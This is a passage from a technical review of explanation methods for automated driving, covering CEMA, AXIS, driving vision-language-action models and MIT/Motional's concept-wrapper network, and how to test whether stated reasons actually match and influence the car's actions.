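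If the simulation runs the real planner on its real inputs, it provides the strongest evidence of causal faithfulness that any of these designs routinely produces. The evidence is still a correlation across runs, so it cannot separate the effects of two events that always occur together. Making the explanation agree with the action takes almost no extra work, because the question starts from something the car did. The explanation is likely to be coherent, since a fixed program writes short sentences, though the planner's own reasoning may be odd. CEMA can also repeat the planner's mistaken predictions. When asked whether turning early into a junction was safe, it replied that there would be no collision "Because vehicle 3 stops." A safety driver would find that useful because it identifies the vehicle to watch.

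In the first of the user study's two surveys, 54 people watched animated videos of the four scenes and wrote their own explanations. In the second, 200 people rated explanations on a five-point scale. For each scene, they saw ten explanations drawn at random from a pool of 30, which contained five from CEMA and the 25 best-rated human ones. CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.3. Human explanations scored 0.16 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. When nothing identified which explanations were CEMA's, the difference was 0.22 and statistically significant.

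Half of the 200 people answered questions about their trust in automated cars before seeing any explanations, and half answered afterwards. Trust was 0.11 higher in the second group, compared with an estimated baseline of 1.53. Gyevnar and colleagues describe trust as still low and suggest that people wanted the car to drive more cautiously. The difference is hard to attribute to CEMA, because on average it produced fewer than two of the ten explanations each person saw per scene. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly trusted the cars more, but they may simply have been more favourable to automated driving. The answers also can't show whether anyone's trust was better calibrated, because that would have required a scene in which the car drove badly for a bad reason.

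### Letting a language model ask the questions

CEMA needs a probabilistic model of how everyone in the scene might behave, and engineers have to code each question by hand. Its successor, AXIS, uses a large language model to choose which alternatives to simulate (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*). The language model can have the simulator add a vehicle, remove one, make one behave differently, or report what one was doing at a given time. The simulator returns the result as text, and the language model drafts an explanation. This can repeat for up to ten rounds, although most of the models stopped earlier, after five on average. For the stop at the crossing, a good first request would be to remove the van. If the car then kept its speed, that would be direct evidence that the van mattered.

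AXIS has had no comparable user study. Its developers tested it on ten scenes with five language models and used another language model, Claude 3.5, as the judge. The judge compared each explanation with one that the researchers had written, and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. All five models scored higher with AXIS than when they explained the scene without simulations, and the best of them rose from 3.59 to 4.23. The researchers counted only AXIS's highest-scoring explanation from all the rounds, which favours AXIS in this comparison, and an operator would have no judge to select that explanation.

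In another test, which is closer to what an operator needs, the judge had to predict the vehicle's next action from four options. With no explanation, it was right 53% of the time. With AXIS, accuracy ranged from 45% to 73% depending on the language model, and for three of the five models it was lower than with the same model's unaided explanation. Each figure has a standard error of about 10 or 11 points, so these differences are weak evidence. The judge also marked explanations down for leaving out exact timings and distances, details that Gyevnár and colleagues think people might find superfluous.

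Replacing a fixed program with a language model makes the explanations richer but weakens the guarantee that they match the planner's behavior. The simulation results are facts about the planner, but the language model may misread them or add to them. In one observed failure, a model queried the simulator about removing a vehicle unrelated to its earlier queries, then based its whole explanation on the result. An engineer could limit this by requiring every causal claim to cite a particular simulated run and checking that the action changed in that run.

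### Writing the reason before the trajectory

In a driving VLA, an encoder turns the camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes, and the network adds the car's recent motion and any instructions. It then generates a piece of reasoning and after that a trajectory. Manalu and colleagues write this as two steps, where *x* is everything the model receives, *c* the reasoning and *a* the trajectory:

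*c* ~ *p*(*c* | *x*), then *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*)

The model first samples its reasoning from a probability distribution that depends on the scene, then samples its trajectory from a distribution that can depend on both the scene and the reasoning. Models differ considerably in how they pass the reasoning to the second step.

AutoVLA uses the most direct route. It has a fixed vocabulary of small movements, each with its own token, and it generates these tokens straight after the text, the same way it generates words. The network can therefore use all of the text when it chooses each movement. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its own driving VLA, describes AutoVLA as switching adaptively between thinking and acting, so it may choose some manoeuvres without any reasoning.

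In ORION, a language model answers several rounds of questions about the scene, and a separate planner generates the trajectory. The language model passes the planner only an embedding (a list of numbers) from a special planning token, not its written answers. An operator can't tell from the text whether these numbers reflect what the model has just written or carry information about the scene that the text leaves out.

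NVIDIA's Alpamayo models combine the two approaches. A language model called Cosmos-Reason writes one sentence linking a cause to a decision, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", and then generates trajectory tokens. A separate decoder turns these tokens into a smooth path of 64 points, about six seconds of driving, by refining random numbers in steps. The decoder also uses the language model's internal state, including the part that represents the sentence. The whole process took 99 milliseconds in road tests, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share this architecture, but of the versions that Manalu and colleagues tested, only Alpamayo-1.5 had reinforcement learning after the initial training on examples.

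*Reasoning-VLA* (2025) describes another approach, a model that uses learned queries to predict a whole stretch of trajectory in a single step. According to Manalu and colleagues, the part of OmniDrive that predicts the trajectory doesn't depend on the reasoning output. OmniDrive's text is therefore a post-hoc explanation, even though the same network produces both the text and the trajectory.

Even when the model uses the text as an input for choosing the trajectory, the text may have no effect on the result. The second step above takes *x* as well as *c* as input, so the network can use the images again and produce a trajectory that depends only on them and the car's recent motion.

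Ordinary training on examples does little to rule this out. Suppose the training data contain a thousand clips of cars stopping at crossings, each with a visible pedestrian, the sentence "Stop for the pedestrian" and a braking trajectory. One network might learn to brake because it has written the sentence, while another learns to write the sentence and to brake separately, each from the images. Both reproduce the examples equally well. Only a clip in which the sentence and the images disagree would distinguish them, and well-prepared training data contain no such clips. The car's recent motion makes it even easier to predict braking without using the sentence, because a car that has begun to slow usually continues to slow.

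Better training sentences should make explanations better grounded and more coherent, but they don't ensure that the explanations match the controller's actions. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier datasets for vague advice to be cautious, irrelevant causes such as sunny weather, and reasons based on events later in the clip, which the driver couldn't have known about. NVIDIA's own dataset links each decision to evidence visible beforehand, using automatic labelling with human involvement. But its labels, like those in BDD-X, were added after the driving was recorded, so a model can learn to explain braking well without using that explanation to decide when to brake.

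*Alpamayo-R1* also reports planning up to 12% more accurate on difficult cases than a version that outputs only trajectories. This doesn't show that the written reasoning influences the trajectory. Training the network to write reasons may have improved its detection of relevant objects, and that could improve planning even if the reasoning it writes has no effect on the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of the reasoning in four driving VLAs moved the trajectories far less than blanking the cameras did. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning addresses the problem directly by rewarding agreement between reasoning and action, but whether the reasoning influences the action still has to be tested.

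Hiding the images from the planner would force the trajectory to depend on the text. But "Stop for the pedestrian" doesn't include the curve of the lane or the distance to the crossing, and a text long enough to include everything the planner needs would be useless to an operator. The concept-wrapper network is a more practical version of the same idea. It makes the planner base its decisions on a set of concepts that people understand.

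### Matching the design to the car and the operator

The choice often depends on what the engineer can access. A team that buys its controller from a supplier and sees only its outputs can build little more than a surrogate. It would do better to show only "The car is stopping" than to add a reason it can't check. A team that owns a planner and a simulator should use simulated alternatives for remote assistants and for reviewing a safety driver's logs, where a delay matters less. The driver of a partly automated car can't read a sentence in time to act on it, so the same team could run the simulations after the car stops and show the result while it is stationary.

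A team using a vision-language-action (VLA) model to drive already has explanatory text from the model. Before displaying that text, the team could run a counterfactual test on each sentence by deleting the object it names from the model's input and checking whether the planned action changes. In any design, the message generator also needs a signal from the emergency-braking backup, or it will explain a trajectory that the car has abandoned.

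| Design | Access needed to the controller | Delay | What the design guarantees | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-based commentary | Logs of the scene and of the car's actions | Very short | The tree used the stated reason | It names something that merely accompanies the real cause |
| Text with strongly aligned attention | The controller's weighted image features | Short, once the frames are in | The text generator sees the road only through the controller's attention | It looks at the right region and gives the wrong reason |
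| Text with weakly aligned attention | The controller's attention weights, during training | Short, once the frames are in | None on the road, only a penalty in training | It looks at a different region from the controller |
| CEMA | The planner, its inputs and a model of other road users | 100 simulated runs per question | The action varied with the stated cause in simulation | The simulation includes something that perception missed |
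| AXIS | The planner and a simulator | Up to ten rounds of simulation and writing | The language model had simulation results to work from | It relies too heavily on the latest result |
| Driving VLA that reasons first | Complete, since the controller writes the text | None beyond the controller's own | The text existed before the trajectory | The trajectory follows the images and ignores the text |

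## Making the planner decide through concepts people understand

The concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, restricts only the planner's last step, the choice between trajectories. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) described it in a preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published a later version on 2 September 2026. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) gives Motional's account of the published work and contrasts CW-Net with natural-language explanations, which are understandable but may be inaccurate.

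### How the concepts get into the decision

The original planner is a neural network that picks from a list. It receives the scene *s*, which consists of the objects that perception has reported, the map and the route. A trajectory generator *G* proposes *k* candidate trajectories, *τ*₁ to *τ*ₖ, and a scene encoder *H* condenses the scene into a list of numbers, *h*. A second encoder, *E*, combines *h* with each candidate in turn, and a reward layer *R* turns the result into a single number:

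*z*ᵢ = *E*(*h*, *τ*ᵢ), then *r*ᵢ = *R*(*z*ᵢ)

The reward *r*ᵢ estimates how closely the candidate resembles what a human driver would do, and the planner chooses the candidate with the highest reward. Kenny and colleagues trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the drivers' goals from their driving.

The numbers in *z*ᵢ mean nothing to a person. CW-Net removes *R* and puts two new parts in its place, a concept classifier *C* and a new reward layer *R*′:

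*c*ᵢ = *C*(*z*ᵢ), then *r*′ᵢ = *R*′(*c*ᵢ)

The classifier gives each candidate trajectory a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. The concepts are types of driving scene, such as "Close to another vehicle", "Approaching stopped vehicle" and "Close to cyclist". The new reward layer compares trajectories using only these scores and never receives *z*ᵢ. Kenny and colleagues base their claim of causal faithfulness on this restriction. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck because everything that affects the decision must pass through a small set of named concepts.

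During training, *H*, *G* and *E* stay frozen, meaning that their internal settings do not change. Only *C* and *R*′ learn, and they learn together. The classifier's targets are labels for the type of scene. The reward layer's target is the trajectory that the original planner would have picked. If that is candidate *j*, the training penalty is

−ln( exp(*r*′ⱼ) / [exp(*r*′₁) + … + exp(*r*′ₖ)] )

which shrinks as the reward of candidate *j* rises above the others. CW-Net therefore learns to copy the original planner's choices, including the bad ones. Freezing the rest saves the cost of training a planner from scratch, but it also means that CW-Net can't add anything that the frozen parts have left out. If *z*ᵢ contains nothing about cyclists, no amount of training will teach *C* to recognise them.

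### A choice between two trajectories

Suppose the car is approaching a van stopped in its lane, and the generator has proposed two trajectories, one that brakes and one that keeps the current speed. The planner chooses between them using *R*′, which in this example is a weighted sum of three concept scores.

| Concept | Weight | Score for braking | Score for keeping speed | Contribution to braking's lead |
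|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Close to another vehicle | −1 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Close to cyclist | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Braking gets a reward of 1.26 and keeping speed gets 0.01, so the car brakes. Four-fifths of that 1.25 difference comes from the concept "Approaching stopped vehicle". If the original planner would also have braked, the training penalty is 0.25. If it would have kept its speed, the penalty is 1.50, and training would adjust the scores and weights to reverse the choice.

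The dashboard in the test car showed the concept scores of the chosen trajectory as percentages. Here it would show "Approaching stopped vehicle 80%" at the top, which is also the main reason for braking. But the highest score isn't always the main reason. If a cyclist were nearby and both trajectories scored 0.90 for "Close to cyclist", the dashboard would show "Close to cyclist 90%" at the top. That score adds the same amount to both rewards, so the lead would still be 1.25 and the car would have braked without the cyclist. A reader of the dashboard would probably get the reason wrong, even though the planner decided using only the concept scores. Showing each concept's contribution to the lead would fix this but make the display more complicated.

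### Good driving scores and poor concept scores

Kenny and colleagues first tested CW-Net in simulation on nuPlan, a large public benchmark for planners. The original planner was competitive with the best entries to the nuPlan challenge, although it was slightly weak at starting from a stop. With CW-Net installed, it performed about as well, differing by less than 1% on every measure in the preprint. The new reward layer had a ranking accuracy of 0.94 to 0.95, which presumably means it agreed with the original planner's choice about 19 times in 20.

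The classifier did much worse at recognising concepts. The preprint reports a mean accuracy of 54%, precision of 23% and recall of 77% on scenes the classifier had not trained on. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the classifier detects. The F1 score, which combines the two and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.31.

Suppose a concept applies in 100 out of 1,000 moments of driving. A classifier with this precision and recall would report it about 335 times and be right 77 times. It would miss the concept in 23 of the remaining 665 moments. So when the dashboard reports a stopped vehicle, it is usually wrong, although it is usually right when it reports none. An operator who used the dashboard to check what they saw on the road would soon learn to ignore it.

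MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the published version of CW-Net was trained on 130 million example scenes, and credits this data with letting it identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. But The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* points out that the validation results in the published supplement still show errors in concept classification.

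A wrong concept score is a failure of grounding, but it can still be faithful to the planner. When more than three-quarters of a concept's detections are wrong, however, the score may not represent that concept at all. The name on the dashboard is part of the explanation, so if the score actually tracks something like "open space ahead is narrowing", then "Approaching stopped vehicle" misdescribes both the planner's reason and the road.

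### Three stops on a closed course

The researchers then put CW-Net on a real car and tested it on a closed course or a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, accompanied by a support engineer and a researcher. The dashboard showed a map with the detected objects, the planned trajectory and the concept percentages. Kenny and colleagues report three situations in which the driver was at first wrong about why the car had stopped.

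In the first case, the car kept stopping shortly before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the dashboard gave "Close to another vehicle" as the reason, and cars were parked alongside. When the driver moved the car further from the parked cars and switched self-driving mode back on, the score fell and the car drove off. This fits the dashboard's explanation, though moving the car may also have changed its position relative to the zone.

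This case is weaker evidence for CW-Net than it looks, because the car used a variant in which the concept classifier ran alongside the reward layer and did not influence the decision. The concept scores were therefore a post-hoc explanation. They led the driver to a useful experiment, but the evidence came from moving the car, not from the guarantee that the bottleneck provides.

In the second situation, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. The score for "Approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the stop, although there was no vehicle in front. The team removed the cone and repeated the run, and the car stopped in the same place. They then stretched the recordings of the two runs in time to line them up and measured the distance between them. The distance was 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for the speed, compared with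 an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events. The two runs were nearly the same, so the cone had not caused the stop.

Removing the cone didn't show that the concept score caused the stop, because the score stayed the same too. CW-Net's design supports that explanation, since the reward layer takes only concept scores as input. So do the road tests, in which the car tended to slow when this score rose above 0.5. An engineer could check more directly by replaying the recording with the score set to zero for every candidate and recomputing the rewards. If the planner then chose to drive on, the phantom vehicle would be the cause of the stop; if it still chose to stop, the cause would be another concept or something outside the reward layer.

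The third situation involved a real cyclist. The driver had instructions to switch on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe while approaching the cyclist, and that speed determined how fast the car went. The car reliably stopped for the cyclist, but the score for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% in every test. Over time, the driver noticed the low score and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds.

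Later analysis found that the driver had been right to worry. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists, so it chose trajectories that would have hit the rider. Rule-based backup systems overrode the planner each time. MIT News describes the backup as an emergency braking procedure that activated when the car got too close.

The reading was weaker evidence than this outcome suggests. According to the preprint, the F1 score for "Close to cyclist" was 0.00, so the classifier essentially never recognised a scene with a cyclist. The reading would have been close to zero near any cyclist, even if the planner responded to cyclists through a different concept, such as "Close to another vehicle". The driver could tell from the reading that something didn't fit, which was a good enough reason to slow down, but only the later analysis established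 that the planner was ignoring the rider.

### Explaining the planner without explaining the car

In the cyclist case, the concept scores were faithful to the planner, correctly indicating that no cyclist was influencing its choice. But they were useless for explaining why the car stopped, because the planner had chosen to keep going. The controller for that stop was the backup, which CW-Net had no access to.

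CW-Net handles one step of the driving process, after perception and trajectory generation. The trajectory generator determines which candidates are available, so if all of them involve stopping, the car will stop whatever the concept scores are. This happened in a fourth situation, which Kenny and colleagues dropped from the study after finding that the generator had caused the stop.

After CW-Net, other software turns the chosen trajectory into movement. The researchers ran their planner on the car with a wrapper for experimental planners. *Lab2Car* (2024) describes private-track tests of the wrapper with a different learned planner, in eight scenes of following a vehicle and nine in which a vehicle cut in. The tests show how much can depend on these later stages. With the wrapper in a baseline configuration, the safety driver had to take over twice because the planner failed to stop for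 the vehicle ahead. Repeating the scenes in simulation confirmed that the planner's trajectory would have led to a collision. On public roads in Las Vegas, the team used the same wrapper to run another planner in a larger system that also had a second planner and a mechanism for choosing between them. In a car like that, an explanation taken from one planner may describe a proposal that the car never used.

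A stop can therefore originate in at least four places, and the concept scores fully explain it in only one of those cases.

| Where the stop originates | What the concept scores tell the operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception reports an object that isn't there | How the planner responded to the object, but not why perception reported it | A shadow that perception labels as a vehicle |
| The trajectory generator offers only trajectories that stop | Nothing about the cause | The situation that Kenny and colleagues dropped |
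| The reward layer prefers to stop | The scores on which the preference depended | The stop beside the traffic cone |
| The backup overrides the planner | Nothing about the cause, though a mismatch may hint at it | The stop for the cyclist |

Engineers could close much of this gap without changing the neural network. With a signal from the backup and the planner's rejected trajectory, the car could show the message "Emergency braking stopped the car. The planner had chosen to continue." A safety driver who read this after the first approach would not have needed several more approaches to notice that a small number wasn't rising. When the planner overlooks a hazard, a display of concepts requires people to notice that something is missing from the screen, which they are slow to do.

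The company's account of the research blurs the distinction between what the planner decides and what the car does. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". A few paragraphs later, he describes the cyclist test, in which the car braked without a concept triggering it. His statement is true of the planner's decisions, but it would be true of the car's actions only if nothing could override the planner.

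### What a concept score can hide

The equations guarantee that the planner bases its decisions on the concept scores. This helps an operator only if the scores measure what their names suggest. Because each score has many decimal places, training can use them to encode other information that helps the planner match its target. Researchers who work on concept bottlenecks call this leakage.

For example, suppose training has given "Close to cyclist" a weight of 500, and the classifier scores this concept at 0.010 for the earlier braking trajectory and 0.014 for the one that keeps speed. The difference has nothing to do with cyclists and might reflect the shape of the road. But it adds 2 to the relative reward of keeping speed, which outweighs braking's lead of 1.25, so the car keeps its speed. The dashboard shows "Close to cyclist 1%" for both trajectories, so nobody reading it could guess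 that this concept determined the car's choice.

A weight of 500 is an exaggeration, but some mixing seems unavoidable in this design. Whether the car is close to a cyclist now is a fact about the scene, so it is the same for a trajectory that brakes and one that doesn't. If the scores depended only on such facts, every candidate trajectory would get the same scores and the same reward, and the planner couldn't choose between them. The scores must therefore also depend on the trajectory. On the most favourable interpretation, a score measures how much the scene and the trajectory together resemble human driving in scenes with that label. That would be a sensible basis for a decision, but an operator wouldn't understand "Close to cyclist 72%" that way.

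The preprint's results are compatible with a good deal of leakage. If the planner relied on the concepts in their ordinary meaning and most detections were wrong, its driving would probably have suffered, but it changed by less than 1%. The change could also be small because the original planner confused the same scenes, in which case CW-Net would have reproduced its mistakes and driven no worse. Or the generator may produce such good candidates that choosing among them matters little. The car tended to slow when the "Approaching stopped vehicle" score went above 0.5, which suggests that this score, at least, meant roughly what its name implies.

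An engineer could check this by rounding every score to a whole percentage before it reaches the reward layer. In the example, 0.010 and 0.014 would both become 0.01, and the leak would disappear. The operator would then see the same numbers for the chosen trajectory as the reward layer receives. If the driving stayed just as good, the later decimal places had carried little of importance. If it got much worse, the dashboard had been leaving out part of the reason. A rounded score could still measure something other than the concept it is named for, so the engineer would also need to compare scenes that differ only in whether the concept is present.

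The planner's explanations can also only use concepts on its list. If the list has no concept for a fallen tree, a tree across the road would have to affect the decision through another concept, probably "Approaching stopped vehicle", and the operator would receive a confident but wrong explanation. Some classifiers make this worse by forcing the scores to add up to 1, so an unfamiliar scene always raises at least one of them. Kenny and colleagues allow for both this type and classifiers that score each concept separately. Separate scores can all be low at once, which could at least alert the operator to a scene outside the list. MIT News mentions extending the list as future work. A longer list would cover more scenes, but it would also give the operator more to read and leave more room for leakage.

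### Concept scores are not an argument

CW-Net does little directly for logical coherence, because it supplies only a set of percentages, which can hardly contradict each other the way sentences can. Some combinations are still impossible, such as 80% for both "Stationary in traffic" and "Travelling at high speed". An engineer could write rules to catch such pairs.

The display doesn't show the connection between reason and action. An operator who sees "Approaching stopped vehicle 80%" while the car brakes infers the connection from common sense, because drivers brake for stopped vehicles. In the planner, the connection is the concept's weight in the reward layer. If that layer is badly trained, the concept might have a negative weight and the car might brake because of a different concept, but the display would still make sense to the operator. Kenny and colleagues give an example of how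 the output might read as a sentence, "I chose to stop based on recognizing that we are approaching a stopped vehicle," but the percentages alone don't establish the "based on."

The system already contains the numbers needed for a proper argument. For the two trajectories above, a short program could subtract one set of weighted scores from the other and write "Braking instead of keeping speed, mainly because the car is approaching a stopped vehicle." That message gives the alternative, the main reason and which option the reason favoured. It would also expose a nonsensical weight. If the weight's sign were reversed, the program would write "Keeping speed instead of braking, mainly because the car is approaching a stopped vehicle," which a safety driver would immediately recognise as a fault. If the reward layer is more complicated than a weighted sum, the program would have to change one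 score at a time and recompute the rewards.

CW-Net can't explain why it gave a concept a high score. An earlier system from the same line of research, the prototype-wrapper network, compared the present situation with specific training examples and could cite them in its explanations. Kenny and colleagues gave up that ability to make the system more robust and to know which part of the training data was affecting the car. They suggest combining the two approaches in future. In the case of the phantom vehicle beside the cone, a stored example might have shown the engineers what the planner had mistaken the situation for.

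### What people learned from the display

To test whether the explanations would help people other than the safety driver, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three road situations in an online study with 120 participants. One group read CW-Net's explanations, and a control group read generic explanations of similar length. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken idea of why the car had stopped. The average rating was 3.37 in the CW-Net group and 5.46 in the control group.

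The difference is large (effect size, Cohen's *d* = 1.58). If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a random person given the concept explanation would agree less with the mistaken idea than a random person from the control group about 87% of the time.

But the study measured whether people gave up a wrong belief, and a persuasive explanation can achieve that without being right. In the situation dropped from the study, CW-Net's explanation swayed participants even though it didn't account for the stop, which the generator had caused. In the parked-cars situation, which stayed in the study, the explanation came from concepts that hadn't influenced the decision. So the results from the 120 participants show that people accept the explanations on the display, but evidence that those explanations are right has to come from the road tests and later analysis.

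The published version came closer to testing whether people could predict the car's behaviour. The Rundown reports two online studies, one with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and one that analysed 99 people after excluding those who failed attention checks. The second compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers reported that explanations improved people's predictions, including during surprising events in the second study. Testing predictions is a better check of a mental model than asking people whether they agree with a belief, and speed and steering information is a more demanding comparison than a generic message.

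The larger study used recordings from public roads, and according to The Rundown, a person was driving the car. The concept scores therefore can't have caused the movements in those recordings. If participants were predicting those movements, the scores must have helped by describing the scene, which an unfaithful explanation could do equally well. The result would then support using concept displays to keep people aware of the road, but it wouldn't show that causal faithfulness made the difference.

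The road evidence has the strengths and weaknesses of a good set of case reports. The car and its mistakes were real, and in two of the three situations somebody changed the scene to test the explanation. But Kenny and colleagues selected the three as "notable situations in which the explanations proved beneficial", so they can't show how often the display is unhelpful or misleading. They refer to "the driver" throughout, and no second driver approached the same cyclist without the concept display. The driver may have become more careful partly because approaching a cyclist repeatedly is unnerving. Tomov also says that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. Explanations would reveal fewer problems in a better planner.

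In all three situations, the driver or the team used the display to decide what to do on the next run. They moved the car, took away the cone or approached more slowly. No one prevented a collision by reading a percentage and taking over in time. According to The Rundown, the researchers' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner and a limited set of scenarios, and says drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

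## Testing whether the explanation agrees with the action and influences it

CW-Net's planner has to use its concept scores, but a driving VLA can produce a trajectory that doesn't depend on the reasoning it writes, so an engineer has to test whether the text affects its driving. Manalu and colleagues tested this in AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They compared the direction each model stated with the direction it drove, edited its reasoning to see how far the trajectory moved, and removed objects from the camera images. An engineer could sensibly follow the same order, because comparing directions needs only existing outputs, while removing objects takes a lot of manual work.

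### Comparing the stated and driven directions

For the comparison, a separate language model picks out scenes in which the reasoning commits the car to moving left or right. The sideways position of the trajectory's last point shows which way the car would go.

AutoVLA went to the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes (93%) from DriveLM, a public set of annotated driving scenes, and in 66 of 74 (89%) from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of real driving. On PhysicalAI-AV, Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 scenes (46%), as already mentioned, and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121 (49%). ORION stated a direction too rarely to give a usable result. The median endpoints of AutoVLA's "left" and "right" trajectories on DriveLM were 7.06 metres apart, while those of Alpamayo-1.5 were 1 centimetre apart.

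The Alpamayo scores may be too harsh, because the last point of a trajectory depends on the shape of the road as well as the manoeuvre. Suppose the road bends gently to the right with a radius of 400 metres. Alpamayo's trajectories cover 6.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 89 metres. By staying in its lane, the car ends up about 10 metres to the right of its original heading. If it moves a metre to the left to pass a parked truck, as its reasoning stated, it still ends up about 9 metres to the right, and the test counts this as a contradiction.

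Roads bend left about as often as right, so a measure dominated by bends would give a score near 50% even for a model that always did what it stated. Alpamayo's sentences often describe small nudges, whereas AutoVLA's 7-metre gap suggests that many of its stated directions were turns at junctions, which a gentle bend can't hide. Manalu and colleagues show individual scenes in which Alpamayo-1.5 fails to make the move it describes, so some of the disagreement is real, but we can't tell from the 46% how common such failures are. Measuring sideways movement from the lane centre would fix this.

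### Editing the reasoning

To test influence, the engineer keeps the scene fixed, replaces the model's reasoning with an edited version, and has the model generate the trajectory again with the same random seed. Two standard measures give the distance between the old and new trajectories. If the trajectories have *H* points each, *w*₁ to *w*ₕ and *w*′₁ to *w*′ₕ, the average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between matching points, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the last two:

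ADE = (|*w*₁ − *w*′₁| + … + |*w*ₕ − *w*′ₕ|) / *H*

FDE = |*w*ₕ − *w*′ₕ|

For example, suppose one trajectory brakes for the crossing at 4 m/s² and stops after 24 metres, while the other continues at 50 km/h for 6.4 seconds. The FDE is 65 metres and the ADE is about 25. These measures are called errors because researchers usually use them to compare a model's trajectory with a human driver's. Here both trajectories come from the model, so a large value means only that the edit moved the trajectory a long way, whether for better or worse.

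A model might react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu and colleagues therefore also give each model a paraphrase of its own reasoning, and subtract the movement that this causes. For an edit *T* in scene *s*, with *D* standing for either ADE or FDE, the effect is

Δ(*s*) = *D*(*a*ₑ, *a*₀) − *D*(*a*ₚ, *a*₀)

where *a*₀ is the trajectory from the model's own text, *a*ₑ the trajectory after the edit and *a*ₚ the trajectory after the paraphrase. If an edit moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the edit's effect is 0.6 metres. The reported results are averages over scenes and three random seeds.

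They used five edits. "Delete" removes the text and "filler" replaces it with a row of dots of the same length, so these two test whether the model needs any text. The other three change the decision. "Swap" inserts a decision sentence from another scene. "Mistake" has a language model rewrite the decision, for example from a nudge to the left around a truck on the right to a nudge to the right around a truck on the left. "Negate" uses a fixed pattern to turn a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian into a statement that the path is clear and the car should proceed.

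For scale, they also blanked the cameras, which moved Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory by an ADE of 3.28 metres. On the same model, "swap" had an effect of 0.475 metres, or 14.5% of the camera effect (0.475 / 3.28). The effect was 0.600 metres (18.3%) for "negate" and 0.639 metres (19.5%) for "mistake". Dividing the other models' average effects in the same way gives the rest of the table.

| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | ADE from blanking the cameras |
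|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION react more when the text is removed than when its meaning is changed. For ORION, the change of meaning called "mistake" has no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo-R1 reacts to "mistake" but hardly at all to the other two changes of meaning. Only Alpamayo-1.5 reacts to all three.

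Changing the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning text alters its trajectory, but deleting the text has almost no effect. The text normally repeats what the model can already get from the images, so the model drives the same way without it. Only text that contradicts the images changes the trajectory. An engineer who tested only deletion would wrongly conclude that the model ignores its reasoning.

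The comparison between models isn't quite fair, however. In the Alpamayo models, the three changes of meaning applied to the whole explanation, which is a single sentence. In AutoVLA they applied only to the part that gives the reason for the action, and in ORION only to the justification that follows the recommended action. The rest of the original text in AutoVLA and ORION stayed in place and presumably supported the original decision. This may partly explain why changing the meaning seemed to have little effect on their actions.

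### Removing the cited object

Removing an object from the scene tests whether the object itself matters, rather than the words that refer to it. Manalu and colleagues take the object named in the model's reasoning, find it in every frame with detection and segmentation software, correct the outlines by hand, and fill the gap with plausible background. Five people rated three removal programs, and the best, ObjectClear, averaged 4.61 out of 5. It also removes shadows and reflections, which could otherwise reveal the missing object. The model then runs again from the start and generates new reasoning and a new trajectory. Manalu and colleagues prepared 157 such removals for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

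The new reasoning never described the removed object as still there, which is good evidence that the models' statements about objects come from the images. The trajectories didn't always change with the reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning first described a nudge to the right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it described a nudge to the left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this mismatch but don't report how often it occurs.

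An engineer can check a stated reason by removing the object it names from the images, but the model still receives the car's real recent motion. If the car had already begun to brake for a pedestrian, this motion alone may keep it braking after the pedestrian is removed. The test should therefore start just before the car reacts. NVIDIA's labelling procedure in *Alpamayo-R1* uses a suitable moment, about half a second before the manoeuvre begins.

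The scene may also contain more than one cause that would be enough to make the car stop. Suppose the car stops at the crossing with both the pedestrian and the van ahead, and explains that it stopped for the pedestrian. A controller that ignores pedestrians but stops for the van would stop here, and so would one that stops for either.

| What the images show | Controller that ignores pedestrians | Controller that stops for either |
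|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and van | Stops | Stops |
| Van only | Stops | Stops |
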